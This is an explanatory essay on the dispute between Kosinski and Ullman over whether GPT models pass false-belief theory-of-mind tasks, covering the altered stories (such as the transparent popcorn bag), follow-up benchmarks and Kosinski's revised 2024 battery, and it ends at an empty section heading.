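# Ullman's altered theory-of-mind stories: the transparent container and the dispute over what language models understand

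## False-belief tests and Kosinski's claim about GPT models

Two psychologists came to opposite conclusions about whether language models can work out what people believe. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Michal Kosinski gave OpenAI's GPT models short stories based on tests for young children and reported that the newest model solved about nine in ten. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman took one of these stories, about a bag of popcorn with a misleading label, and made the bag clear plastic, so that anyone who found it could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, the model with the best results in Kosinski's first report, still predicted that the person in the story would believe the label.

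The dispute is about theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want, know or feel. The phrase goes back to a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Psychologists treat it as a basis for communication, empathy and moral judgment. Engineers would like machines to have something similar so that, for instance, a self-driving car could anticipate what a pedestrian intends to do.

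### The two classic tasks

The usual test for theory of mind in children is the false-belief task, a story about a character who believes something untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. Kosinski and Ullman both used two long-established types.

In an unexpected contents task, a container's label does not match what is inside. Josef Perner, Susan Leekam and Heinz Wimmer introduced the task in 1987, and many psychologists call it the Smarties task, after the sweets. An experimenter shows a child a candy box that turns out to hold pencils, then asks what somebody else would expect to find in it. In Kosinski's version, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label but cannot see inside. The right answer is that Sam thinks the bag holds chocolate.

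In an unexpected transfer task, somebody moves an object while a character is away. Wimmer and Perner published the original in 1983. *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* (Cottier, 2023) describes the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, which researchers first used with autistic children in 1985. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In Kosinski's version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home unaware of the move, and the right answer is that he will look in the basket.

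Psychologists take a correct answer as evidence of theory of mind because a child who only reports the facts will get it wrong, answering "popcorn" and "box". To answer "chocolate" and "basket", the child has to set aside what she knows and work out what the character believes from what the character has seen. If the character's belief were correct, children who reported the facts and children who worked out the belief would give the same answer, and psychologists could not tell them apart. Children typically pass before the age of five, according to the Cognitive Science Society.

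This inference assumes that there is no easier way to get the right answer. That is fairly safe to assume for a four-year-old seeing the puppets for the first time, but less safe for a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text, including discussions of these tests.

### How Kosinski tested the models

Kosinski gave each model a story followed by an unfinished sentence (a "prompt") and recorded how the model completed it. One prompt concerned the facts and two concerned the character's belief. He worded the prompts so that the first word of the model's completion would reveal its answer. For example, "The bag contains" could lead to "some popcorn" or "a lot of popcorn", whereas "full of" would probably be followed directly by the name of the food. He reset the model after every completion so that one answer could not influence the next.

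A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The completion probability is the probability it gives to a particular word, such as "popcorn" or "chocolate". Unlike the chosen word alone, these probabilities show whether the model strongly favored its answer or nearly gave the other one.

On the popcorn story, GPT-3.5 gave these results:

| Prompt | "popcorn" | "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
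| Facts: "She can clearly see that it is full of" | 100% | 0% |
| Belief: "She believes that the bag is full of" | 0% | 99% |
| Belief, indirect: "She loves eating" | 14% | 82% |

Kosinski added the indirect prompt because the word "believes" might hint at the answer. People seldom mention a belief unless there is something odd about it, so a model could learn to follow "believes" with whatever is false. In the indirect prompt, Sam is delighted to find the bag, and the model has to fill in what she loves eating. "Chocolate" was still the most likely completion, though by a smaller margin. In its longer completions, GPT-3.5 added without being asked that Sam was mistaken and should have looked inside.

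The results were the same for the cat story. GPT-3.5 gave "box" a probability of 100% when the prompt asked where the cat would jump out from. It gave "basket" 98% both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

Kosinski then gave the model the stories one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of its answers changed. After the opening sentence about a bag of popcorn, "popcorn" was the more likely answer for what Sam loves eating. After the story mentioned the label and said that Sam had never seen the bag before, "popcorn" and "chocolate" were each at about 50%. "Chocolate" rose to about 80% after the story said that she cannot see inside the bag. When Sam opened it, "popcorn" rose to about 100%.

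Kosinski added two moves to the cat story, both of which John sees. The model's probability that John would look in the basket was 80% after he put the cat there. It fell to 10% when Mark moved the cat while John watched, and rose again when John put it back. It stayed high when Mark moved the cat while John was away. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because it counts against the model using a crude rule such as "people look where they last put things", though it comes from a single story.

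The popcorn story mentions each food twice, so word frequency alone does not favor either answer. As a further check, Kosinski shuffled the words of each of the two stories into 10,000 random orders and repeated the prompts. GPT-3.5 then produced the right combination of three answers 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for the cat story, against 12.5% for blind guessing between two words. The model was therefore using the order of the words and not just their number. It could still have relied on a superficial pattern in the sentences, since shuffling would destroy such a pattern along with the plot.

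### The scores and the comparison with children

The full battery had 40 stories, 20 of each type, which research assistants wrote for the study without knowing its hypothesis. Each story came in two versions with the correct answers swapped, so that the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate" had a twin full of chocolate and labelled "popcorn". A model got credit for a story only if it answered all three prompts correctly in both versions. Somebody choosing between the two words at random would manage that about once in 64 attempts. (Kosinski later made the rule stricter still, in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*.)

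Kosinski posted the preprint in February 2023 and revised it in March, after the release of GPT-4. Press reports and later papers often mix up the figures from the two versions.

| Model | February version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, davinci-001 (2020) | about 30%; below five-year-olds | about 40%; 3.5-year-olds |
| GPT-3, davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70%; seven-year-olds | 70%; six-year-olds |
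| GPT-3.5, davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93%; nine-year-olds | 90%; seven-year-olds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | not yet released | 95%; better than seven-year-olds |

GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models solved almost nothing in either version. Bloom, an open model about as large as GPT-3, did roughly as well as davinci-001.

The gaps at the top of the table are small. GPT-3.5 solved 37 of the 40 stories in the February version and 36 in the March version, and GPT-4 solved 38. The rise from davinci-001 to davinci-003 is far too large to dismiss. Kosinski told Gilson (2023), in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, that he had given 20 such stories to early GPT models, found that they did badly and put the project aside. When he tried again in January 2023, "suddenly, the model started getting all of those tasks right".

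The comparisons with children's ages deserve less weight than the headlines gave them. The age Kosinski assigned to GPT-3.5 fell from nine in the February version of his paper to seven in the March version, mostly because he took the children's results from a different study. The age for davinci-002 fell by a year even though its score stayed the same. The February version relies on a 2012 paper by Candida Peterson, Henry Wellman and Virginia Slaughter, and puts five-year-olds at 43%. The March version relies on a 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson, and gives the same 43% for children of three and a half.

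The children also did not take the same test. Kosinski argues that the written format is in some ways harder, because the models had no puppets or drawings to help them, had to solve several variants of each story, and had to supply a word where children often just answer yes or no. These are fair points about difficulty, but they do not help much in determining whether a child and a model that both pass do so by the same means.

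### Kosinski's dilemma

As far as anyone knew, OpenAI had not tried to build theory of mind into the models, and Kosinski saw no research showing how to do it. He proposed that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language. Written language is full of people with conflicting beliefs, so something that works like theory of mind would help a system predict it. To continue a sentence like "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", for example, it helps to track who believes what and to know that Akasha may not be happy. Kosinski cited precedents such as image-recognition networks that learned to count objects without any training in counting. He also noted that language skill and theory of mind are correlated in children, and that people with very little exposure to language acquire theory of mind late.

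Kosinski thought the alternative was that the models had found some unknown pattern in language that yields the right answers without theory of mind, an explanation he called "quite extraordinary". The psychologists who designed the tests had presumably not noticed any such pattern. If one exists, children might be using it too, and decades of research based on these tests would need to be re-examined. His argument implies that either the models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it.

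The argument is strong because it holds children and machines to the same standard. Psychologists cannot directly check how a four-year-old arrived at "basket", yet they accept her answer. Kosinski asks why they would refuse the same answer from a machine. Ullman thought that this put the dilemma "nicely", and described Kosinski as accepting both the tests and the models' ability. Kosinski's own wording is a little more guarded. He uses "may have" in the title and "ToM-like ability" in the abstract, and in the February version he asks readers to interpret the results with caution.

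People who repeated the claim left out much of this caution. A book excerpt that Fortune (2026) published in June still describes the paper as documenting that GPT-4 had the ability.

### Memorization and shortcuts

The first objection, which Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, AI researchers at New York University, raised in a February 2023 essay called "How Not to Test GPT-3", was that the tests were in the models' training data. They wrote that GPT-3 had "almost certainly read about this experiment again and again and again" (quoted in Bjarnason 2023). The Sally-Anne test appears in textbooks, encyclopedias and news articles, usually with the answer and an explanation, so a model might have memorized the answer.

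Kosinski told Gilson that his stories were new, customized so that the models would be unfamiliar with them. Some readers of Marcus's newsletter took his side in the comments, and one pointed out that the presence of a test in the training data does not prove that a model passes it by copying. Another disputed a counterexample in the essay, in which Anne leaves a bookmark at page 120 and her brother moves it to page 60 while she is out of the room. The reader argued that Anne can see the bookmark when she comes back, so it is sensible for her to believe it is at page 60. When he reworded the question so that Anne had not yet returned, ChatGPT answered page 120. One exchange with a chatbot is weak evidence, but the complaint about the wording was reasonable, because an answer marked wrong counts against a model only if the story rules that answer out.

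New stories rule out the simplest form of memorization, in which a model repeats a stored answer about Sally and her marble. But the model could still use a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure.

The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Germany by seeming to add, subtract and tell the time, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* retells his story. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans did badly whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of his sight. Hans had been reacting to slight movements that people made unintentionally as the taps reached the right number. He could correctly answer sums he had never seen before without being able to do arithmetic. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), a paper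 on language models, calls shortcuts of this kind "shallow heuristics".

A fairly simple shortcut could work on Kosinski's battery, because the character is mistaken in all 40 stories. For the contents stories, a model could answer the belief prompts with whatever word is on the label. For the transfer stories, it could name the place where the object no longer is. Both rules still work in the swapped versions, and a model could have learned them from published descriptions of the classic tests without having seen any of the new stories. This makes the explanation that Kosinski found extraordinary somewhat less surprising, since the pattern only has to hold across stories that share one plan, not across language in general.

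The sentence-by-sentence results are evidence against this, because GPT-3.5's predictions changed when Sam opened the bag and when John watched the cat being moved. A model that always named the label, or the empty container, would not have done that. Pfungst showed that Hans relied on a cue by keeping the question the same and removing the cue. The equivalent test for a language model keeps the misleading label in the story but gives Sam another way to know about the popcorn.

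## Ullman's eight altered stories and GPT-3.5's answers

Ullman ran this test the same month Kosinski posted his first version. He took the two stories that Kosinski had examined most closely, the bag of popcorn and the cat in the basket, and rewrote each in four ways. After each change, the character should know the truth or at least no longer have a reason to believe something false. He gave the stories to GPT-3.5 with Kosinski's belief prompts and recorded the completion probabilities. He tested only this model, the best of those Kosinski had tested at the time, and expected less powerful models to fail wherever it failed.

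Most of the rewritten stories are true-belief controls, which are false-belief stories changed slightly in a way that should make the character's belief correct. They are easier than the originals in one respect, because reporting the facts is enough. A three-year-old who gets the original wrong by answering "popcorn" would get the transparent-bag version right without considering Sam at all. A model that answers "chocolate" is making a different mistake from the one young children make, because it attributes a false belief to someone who has no reason to hold one.

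### The transparent bag

Ullman deleted the sentence "She cannot see what is inside the bag" from Kosinski's story and added that the bag is made of "transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside". He left the rest almost unchanged, and Sam still reads the label, which says "chocolate". The right answer is that she believes the bag is full of popcorn, because she can see the popcorn as she reads the label.

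When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 95% probability of completing "She believes that the bag is full of" and gave "popcorn" 0%. With the original bag, the probability of "chocolate" was 99%.

The two answers were much closer on the indirect prompt, about what Sam loves eating. With the transparent bag, Ullman reported "chocolate" at 50% and "popcorn" at 38%, compared with 82% and 14% for the original story.

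The gap between the two prompts fits Kosinski's worry about the word "believes", since the model favored the false answer far more strongly when the prompt contained that word. But the rise in "popcorn" is weak evidence that the model inferred what Sam could see. A model whose answers depended less on Sam and more on the food in the bag would shift in the same direction.

### The other seven stories

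In the table, the "old answer" was correct in Kosinski's original story. It is "chocolate" in the bag stories and the container where John left the cat in the cat stories. The "new answer" is "popcorn" or the box Mark moved the cat to. The second prompt is "She loves eating" in the bag stories and "will look for the cat" in the cat stories.

| Story | Change | "Believes" or "thinks": old / new answer | Second prompt: old / new answer |
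|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The bag is transparent | 95% / 0% | 50% / 38% |
| 1B | Sam cannot read | 98% / 0% | 78% / 15% |
| 1C | A friend tells Sam about the popcorn | 97% / 2% | 81% / 13% |
| 1D | Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% / 10% | 63% / 35% |
| 2A | The cat's containers are transparent | 94% / 0% | 90% / 2% |
| 2B | The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% / 0% | 74% / 25% |
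| 2C | Mark tells John by telephone | 97% / 0% | 94% / 3% |
| 2D | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% / 1% | 54% / 43% |

Each change tests a different way of coming to know something, or of failing to.

Three of the eight stories concern sight. One uses the transparent bag. In another, Ullman replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one, so that John could see the cat when he came home. In the third, he kept the ordinary containers but had John and Mark put the cat on top of them, which makes it visible without requiring the reader to know anything about glass. The reader still has to tell "on" from "in", and Ullman notes that GPT-3.5's failure could come from poor reasoning about spatial relations or about the scene as a whole. Image generators of the time also had trouble with these words.

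In the story about literacy, the bag is opaque again and Sam looks at the label, but she cannot read the word on it.

Two stories concern testimony. In one, Sam's friend tells her before she enters the room that the bag has popcorn in it and that she should ignore the label. In the other, Mark calls John to say he is about to move the cat to the box. Both stories state that the listener believes what they hear. GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes when John instead called Mark and asked him to move the cat.

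The story in which Sam fills the bag tests whether the model takes account of what she must remember. She puts the popcorn in, closes the bag and writes the label, then looks at the bag and reads "chocolate". Ullman reports that in several stories, which he does not list, a label that the character read at the end strongly affected the answer. He presents this story as an extreme case. The result may therefore depend as much on the order of the sentences as on Sam's memory.

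In the last story, the cat, the containers and the move stay the same, but John and Mark both come back and the question is about Mark. Ullman considered this the simplest change to the cat story because it adds no new objects or conversations. He suspected that the model had learned from many versions of the Sally-Anne test to name the place where the object no longer is, whoever the question is about. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 99% probability as the place where Mark thinks the cat is.

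On the direct prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the old answer at least 87% in all eight stories. Its results on the second prompt were less uniform. The old answer was still far ahead in the telephone story and the glass chest story, but when the question was where Mark would look, the model was close to evenly split. In the original cat story, it had given "basket" 98% for where John would look. GPT-3.5's answers therefore depended somewhat on who was looking, though not enough for it to get the answer right.

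Ullman picked these eight stories by hand, and he does not report how many other changes he tried or how many of those the model handled correctly. He also reports only the prompts about belief. Without the prompt about the facts, readers can't check whether GPT-3.5 kept track of where the cat was in the rewritten stories.

### Do the stories have one right answer?

The wording of Marcus and Davis's bookmark story allowed more than one sensible answer, and one could object to Ullman's stories on the same grounds. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the stories about the transparent bag and the friend. Ullman admits that one could imagine Sam forgetting what her friend said or changing her mind, but nothing in the story suggests either. The story in which Sam fills the bag herself is odd, since she has no apparent reason to label popcorn as chocolate, but she can hardly be mistaken about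 what she put in it.

When Sam cannot read, neither "popcorn" nor "chocolate" is a right answer. She cannot see into the bag or use the label, so she has no grounds for believing it contains either food. Ullman allows for this by saying that his changes should lead Sam to believe the bag contains popcorn, "or at least" not chocolate. The model's mistake is its confidence in giving "chocolate" a probability of 98%, since a careful human reader who had to choose between the two words would be guessing.

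The cat stories have a more serious problem. Kosinski's original ends with the statement that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", and Ullman kept this sentence, or a plural version of it, in all four. In the glass chest story it comes right after John enters the room. A reader could reasonably take it to mean that John doesn't know the cat was moved, since that was its only purpose in the original. It does not strictly contradict the answer "box", because John could see the cat in the box without knowing how it got there. But the story also never mentions that John looks at the containers. He may have only just come through the door and still expect the cat to be where he left it.

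Ullman anticipated part of this objection. He reports that the errors persisted when he added that John looks carefully around the room, and when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail was sticking out of the box. He gives no probabilities for these versions. The story with the cat on top of the containers includes the sentence "John looks around the room", and GPT-3.5 still gave "basket" a probability of 97%, so the failures cannot all be explained by John not having looked yet. However, the second prompt is awkward in both stories, because John would not need to look for a cat he can see.

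In the story about Mark, the sentence becomes "They don't know what happened in the room when they were away." If "away" means the time when both men were out, the story is consistent. Mark moved the cat before he left, so he should look in the box. But "away" can also cover the whole time John was at school, including when Mark moved the cat. The sentence would then mean that Mark doesn't know about something he did himself. "Box" is still the better answer, because most people would assume that Mark remembers the move. Leaving the sentence out would have been an easy way to test whether it caused GPT-3.5's answer, but Ullman does not report such a version.

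Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), in *ToMChallenges*, object to using the transparent bag story as a test of theory of mind. They argue that a valid test must make the respondent represent someone's mental state and distinguish it from their own. In the transparent bag story, Sam and the reader believe the same thing. Answering correctly also requires knowing what people can see through a transparent bag and judging whether Sam would trust the label or her eyes. Ma and colleagues conclude that the story may not be directly related to theory of mind.

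They are right that a correct answer would prove little. A wrong answer is more informative because it raises doubts about how the model got the original story right. But it doesn't show which step went wrong, and a model could get the story about the transparent bag wrong because of what it had learned about plastic.

### The larger test by Shapira and colleagues

Natalie Shapira and seven colleagues turned Ullman's examples into a test set in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, which they posted in May 2023 and published in March 2024. They began with Kosinski's 40 stories and wrote up to four altered versions of each, one for every type of change Ullman made to that kind of story. For the contents stories they also wrote versions with a correct label, in which Mark might be looking for wine but find a bottle of beer labelled "beer". One author wrote each new story and another checked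 it. The full set has 183 items, 110 about contents and 73 about transfer.

Shapira and colleagues could not get word probabilities from GPT-4 or the chat version of GPT-3.5, so they used multiple-choice questions. They showed each model one unrelated example to establish the format, then scored its answers to the two questions about the character's belief. Guessing between the two objects would score about 50%.

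The results for the transfer stories were as follows. The older model is davinci-002, from January 2022.

| Transfer stories | davinci-002 | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief stories | lower than GPT-4 | 97.5% |
| A trusted person tells the character | lower than GPT-4 | 83.3% |
| Question about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Object "on" the containers | 71.4% | 0% |
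| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 did much better than davinci-002 on some of these and much worse on others, which contradicts Ullman's expectation that weaker models would fail wherever the strongest one did. Davinci-002's higher scores on some do not show that it understood people better. It solved only 70% of the original stories in Kosinski's tests, and a model that sometimes just gives the object's actual location will score lower on the originals and higher on the altered versions.

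GPT-4's scores are also evidence against the simplest shortcut, which is to always name the place where the object no longer is. A model that did this would have scored zero on all four types of altered story. GPT-4 scored zero on two, but it usually answered correctly when somebody had told the character about the move or when the question was about the person who had moved the object. GPT-3.5's answers to Ullman's four cat stories do fit the shortcut.

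The two zeros come from the types of change where Ullman's wording is most open to dispute, since the character has to notice the object when they come back into the room. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions could be ambiguous, and report that GPT-4 sometimes answered "none of the above" or "both", which is a reasonable reply to a story about someone who cannot read a label.

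The contents stories with transparent containers are better evidence, because they do not depend on a person noticing something across a room. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* shows the scores for these stories only in a chart, and its text lists transparent containers both among the changes that newer models handled better and among those they handled worse. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues report in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored 18.8% in the earlier study. They repeated the test with slight changes, asking each question 20 times and swapping the contents and the label to cancel out any association between a food and its container. GPT-3.5 scored 22% and GPT-4 scored 20%.

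These scores are far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the models were systematically choosing the label. Nearly all the models from davinci-002 onward did well on the stories with correct labels, as would a model that named the label every time. There were exceptions, such as one of the 14 transparent-container stories in the repeat by Pi and colleagues, which GPT-4 got right all 20 times.

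Most of this is not visible in an overall average. Over the whole set, including questions about the facts, GPT-4 answered 75% correctly and davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that Ullman had tested, answered 79%. When Shapira and colleagues gave credit for a story only if every answer was right, the scores fell to 57% and 61%.

All these scores are now out of date, since they come from models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI retired the chat version of GPT-3.5 before Pi and colleagues could finish their experiments on it. Ullman expected his results to become outdated quickly. He compared testing any one model to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth had to fill a basin with holes in it.

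Shapira and colleagues accept that the transparent container requires some knowledge of physics, which they suggest a blind baby would also lack. Another of their examples, which involves no glass, labels or telephone calls, avoids this problem. Natalie hides a ring in one of two boxes, and Michal moves it to the other while Natalie is still in the room. Asked where Natalie would look for the ring, ChatGPT chose the first box, saying that she had not seen Michal move it.

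## What the failures prove: Ullman's argument and Kosinski's reply

GPT-3.5 still gets most of the stories right when Kosinski's 40 are pooled with Ullman's eight. Ullman expected readers to combine the results this way and conclude that the model passes, and he argued that they shouldn't.

### One failure against many successes

In his example, somebody claims that a machine has learned to multiply, and others suspect that it has only memorized pairs of questions and answers. The machine gets 100 problems like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but the average is the wrong thing to look at, because a machine with a memorized list would also get the first 100 problems right. Only the last problem distinguishes memorizing from multiplying, since a general method for multiplying should also work on larger numbers.

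A model that only repeats the label gets the original popcorn story right but the transparent-bag version wrong, which makes the first story like 5 × 5 and the second like 213 × 261. Every story in Kosinski's first battery involved a false belief, so adding more like them could not have shown whether a model was doing more than repeating the label.

One weakness of the analogy is that a person who knows how to multiply could easily get 213 × 261 wrong, since it takes nine small multiplications and some careful adding. Ullman's stories are better evidence in this respect. The story about the transparent bag is about as long as the original, and a reader can get it right just by reporting what is in the bag. A probability of 95% for the wrong answer also doesn't look like a slip.

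Ullman concludes that GPT-3.5 has not learned "anything like Theory-of-Mind", which is more than his argument supports. The failures show that the model lacked a general method, but a partial ability that works when a character is out of the room and fails when she looks through clear plastic would produce the same results.

### Where to start, and why Ullman offered no benchmark

Ullman also thinks researchers should doubt from the outset that a model has theory of mind. People see faces in clouds and attribute intentions to the wind, and he expects them to make the same mistake with language models. When somebody claims that a model has developed theory of mind, he would "start by presuming strongly" that it has not.

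This bias is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation. It is a weaker reason to distrust Kosinski's scores, which depend on whether the model's next word is "popcorn" or "chocolate". The bias could still affect what people conclude from the scores.

Researchers who study animals have a similar rule, Morgan's Canon, under which they should prefer explanations that involve simpler mental abilities. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend similar caution with language models in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski. They concede that the canon may lack justification, but they want researchers to rule out simple learned associations before crediting a model with theory of mind. A rule like this only determines who has to produce the evidence.

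Ullman expected readers to complain that he had given them eight examples and no systematic test. He suggested building one by varying what the characters can see, having somebody they trust tell them the truth, and asking about everyone in the story. He chose not to build it himself because developers could train a model on it. The model would then do better on similar stories, and nobody would know what it had learned. In a footnote he apologized that his own paper was probably already "shooting future researchers in the foot". Without a systematic test, readers can't calculate from his paper how often a model fails.

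### A test that works for children but not for machines

Kosinski's dilemma was that either the models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman first answered that GPT-3.5 does not really pass the tests. He thought later models might well pass them, along with many altered versions, and argued that the dilemma would fail even then.

His reason is that people judge a mind partly by the process behind its behavior. A customer can ignore a recording of "have a nice day" set off by a sensor at a shop door, but it would be rude to ignore a shop assistant who said it. Ullman cites a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but most people would not call it intelligent once they knew how it worked.

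A researcher can therefore trust the false-belief task with children and doubt it with language models. Children hear far less language than a model processes in training, and Ullman thinks there is reason to believe that children's minds are structured differently. Other tests for people have the same limitation, as when a patient has memorized the letters on an eye chart and the chart no longer measures eyesight.

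Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, treat this as a more fundamental challenge than the worry about memorized stories, because it raises doubt about whether we can learn anything about models from tests designed for people. The argument also leaves unclear what would change a sceptic's mind.

Ullman believes that a computer could in principle have any human mental ability, and he points to existing programs that infer people's goals and beliefs from their actions. He does not say what evidence about a language model's inner workings would satisfy him.

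Kosinski's reply, in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, draws on Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett, who argued that behavior is the only way to tell whether anyone else thinks. We credit other people with beliefs without inspecting their brains, a practice Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

Kosinski also responds to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language. Kosinski agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but compares him to a single neuron. He then imagines a perfect copy of a Chinese speaker's brain in which a tiny room of this kind replaces each neuron. The copy should have theory of mind although no single room does, so the ability must appear somewhere between one room and the whole brain. Kosinski leaves readers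 to decide whether current models have reached that point. His argument supports the view that a network of simple parts could have theory of mind, which Ullman already accepts. It doesn't establish whether GPT-4 has it.

### Swans and regattas

Kosinski makes three objections to the way critics interpret failures. The wording here comes from the February 2024 version of his paper.

Kosinski calls Ullman's eight examples anecdotal. He compares stories that a model cannot solve to white swans and stories it can solve to black swans. Finding a few white swans does not prove that there are no black ones, or show the proportion of each.

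Kosinski is right about the proportion, especially since Ullman did not report how many variations he tried. One of Ullman's results shows how unstable a single example can be. He first reported that GPT-3.5 favored "chocolate" on both prompts about the transparent bag. He later corrected this because his text had apparently contained an extra space before "Sam finds the bag". With a single space, the model favored "popcorn" by 58% to 36% on the prompt about what Sam loves eating, but still gave "chocolate" 95% on the prompt about what she believes. The correction weakens Ullman's evidence, but it would also be odd for a model that understood Sam's situation to change its answer because of a space.

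However, the black swan analogy does not address the multiplication argument. Solved stories, the black swans in this analogy, would refute the claim that a model can never solve such a story. But Ullman disputes the claim that the model has a general ability, and a clear failure on an easy story is a counterexample to that claim.

The criticism that Ullman's evidence was anecdotal was also out of date by 2024, because Shapira and colleagues had turned his examples into a set of 183 items. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, quote Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that models lack robust theory of mind and rely on shallow heuristics. Kosinski cites Shapira and colleagues' study among those that found "ToM-like capabilities" but does not discuss its failure rates.

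Kosinski's second objection is that no study can prove that a model lacks theory of mind, just as seeing only white swans can't prove that black ones don't exist. The objection is statistically sound, but it also weakens his own claim that the ability emerged in newer models. That claim requires older models to have lacked the ability, and his evidence that they did is that they failed the tests.

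Kosinski's third objection is that someone can fail a test because they lack other knowledge it requires. He recalls an intelligence test that some underprivileged children failed because they did not know that a regatta is a boat race. GPT-3.5 might likewise have failed the stories about transparent containers because it did not understand transparency.

Ullman has since accepted much of this. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write that researchers should hesitate to blame a lack of theory of mind if a model fails because it does not know what "transparency" means. They call the need for knowledge like this an auxiliary demand, and warn that harder tests tend to add more such demands.

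The objection covers only some of Ullman's stories. A reader doesn't need to know anything about plastic to see that Sam knows what she put in the bag herself, or that she believes a friend who has told her about the popcorn. Even the story about the transparent bag includes the words "so you can see what is inside", which the model only had to apply to Sam.

### The 2024 battery

Kosinski also changed his test in response to reviewers' comments, revising the stories and adding true-belief controls. His paper *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* went through seven versions between February 2023 and November 2024.

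Kosinski kept the 40 tasks, but each now has four stories: one false-belief story and three controls. Each story also has a reversed version, as the false-belief stories did before. For each of the eight stories, the model completes one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief. It has to get all 16 right to solve the task. Somebody guessing between two words each time would do that about once in 65,000 attempts.

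In the popcorn task, the prompt about belief now has Sam phone a friend about the bag she has found, and the model fills in what she says is in it. This avoids the word "believes", which could have hinted at the answer. Kosinski ran each prompt 1,000 times on GPT-4 to see how often it gave each answer.

| Popcorn story | What Sam knows | Right answer | GPT-4 gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | She reads the label and does not look inside | chocolate | 100% |
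| Open container | She looks inside, then reads the label | popcorn | 88.5% |
| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | popcorn | 99.7% |
| Informed protagonist | Her cousin tells her, and she believes it | popcorn | 99.6% |

In the controls for the transfer tasks, John sees Mark move the cat, Mark phones John to tell him about it, or Mark puts the cat back where he found it. Kosinski also removed the ambiguous sentence about John not knowing what happened in the room and had the characters close the containers.

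GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks), which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds. Davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that Ullman had tested, solved 20%. Kosinski reports the same scores in the final version of *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and suggests there that a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged.

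The results bear out Ullman's suspicion about the older model, davinci-003. It had solved 90% of the original stories, but only 60% (24 tasks) after Kosinski revised them, even though the characters still had false beliefs for the same reasons. When it also had to recognize true beliefs in the controls, it solved only eight of those 24 tasks, or 20% of the total.

Part of the second drop arises because a model must answer 16 prompts correctly to pass a task with controls, but only four to pass one without. If davinci-003 had made errors at random and at the same rate throughout, its score would have fallen from 60% to about 13% (0.6⁴). Errors probably cluster in the harder stories, so the real effect would be smaller. But because the score requires all 16 answers to be right, it doesn't show whether true beliefs were the problem, as separate scores for each control would.

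GPT-4's result is much harder to explain away. A model that always assumed a false belief, always repeated the label or always reported the facts would have failed every task. GPT-4 solved 30 of the 40. Kosinski concedes that memory, chance or language patterns probably account for some of its answers, but he thinks a superficial pattern is unlikely to produce the right answers across all eight stories.

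He also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two types of task, and suggests that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, might explain both. The correlation is weak support for this because newer models were better at understanding stories in general, which alone could raise both scores.

A more important gap in the battery is that none of the controls uses a transparent container. In the "open container" story, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, so the text makes it explicit that she has seen the popcorn. In Ullman's version, the model must infer from the bag's material that she can see it. Kosinski's regatta objection is a reason to distinguish the two stories, but he did not test the transparent version separately. A model could therefore pass his contents tasks by following a somewhat longer rule, such as repeating the label unless the character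 looks inside or somebody tells her what is there.

Pang and colleagues proposed a transparent container as a test of this kind of learned pattern. They suspect that developers trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, and they expect a model trained this way to attribute false beliefs where there are none. Their only evidence for this training is a sudden rise in scores. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer to most of Shapira and colleagues' transparent-container stories, but a model could also fail them because it doesn't understand transparency.

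### Matching answers and matching computations

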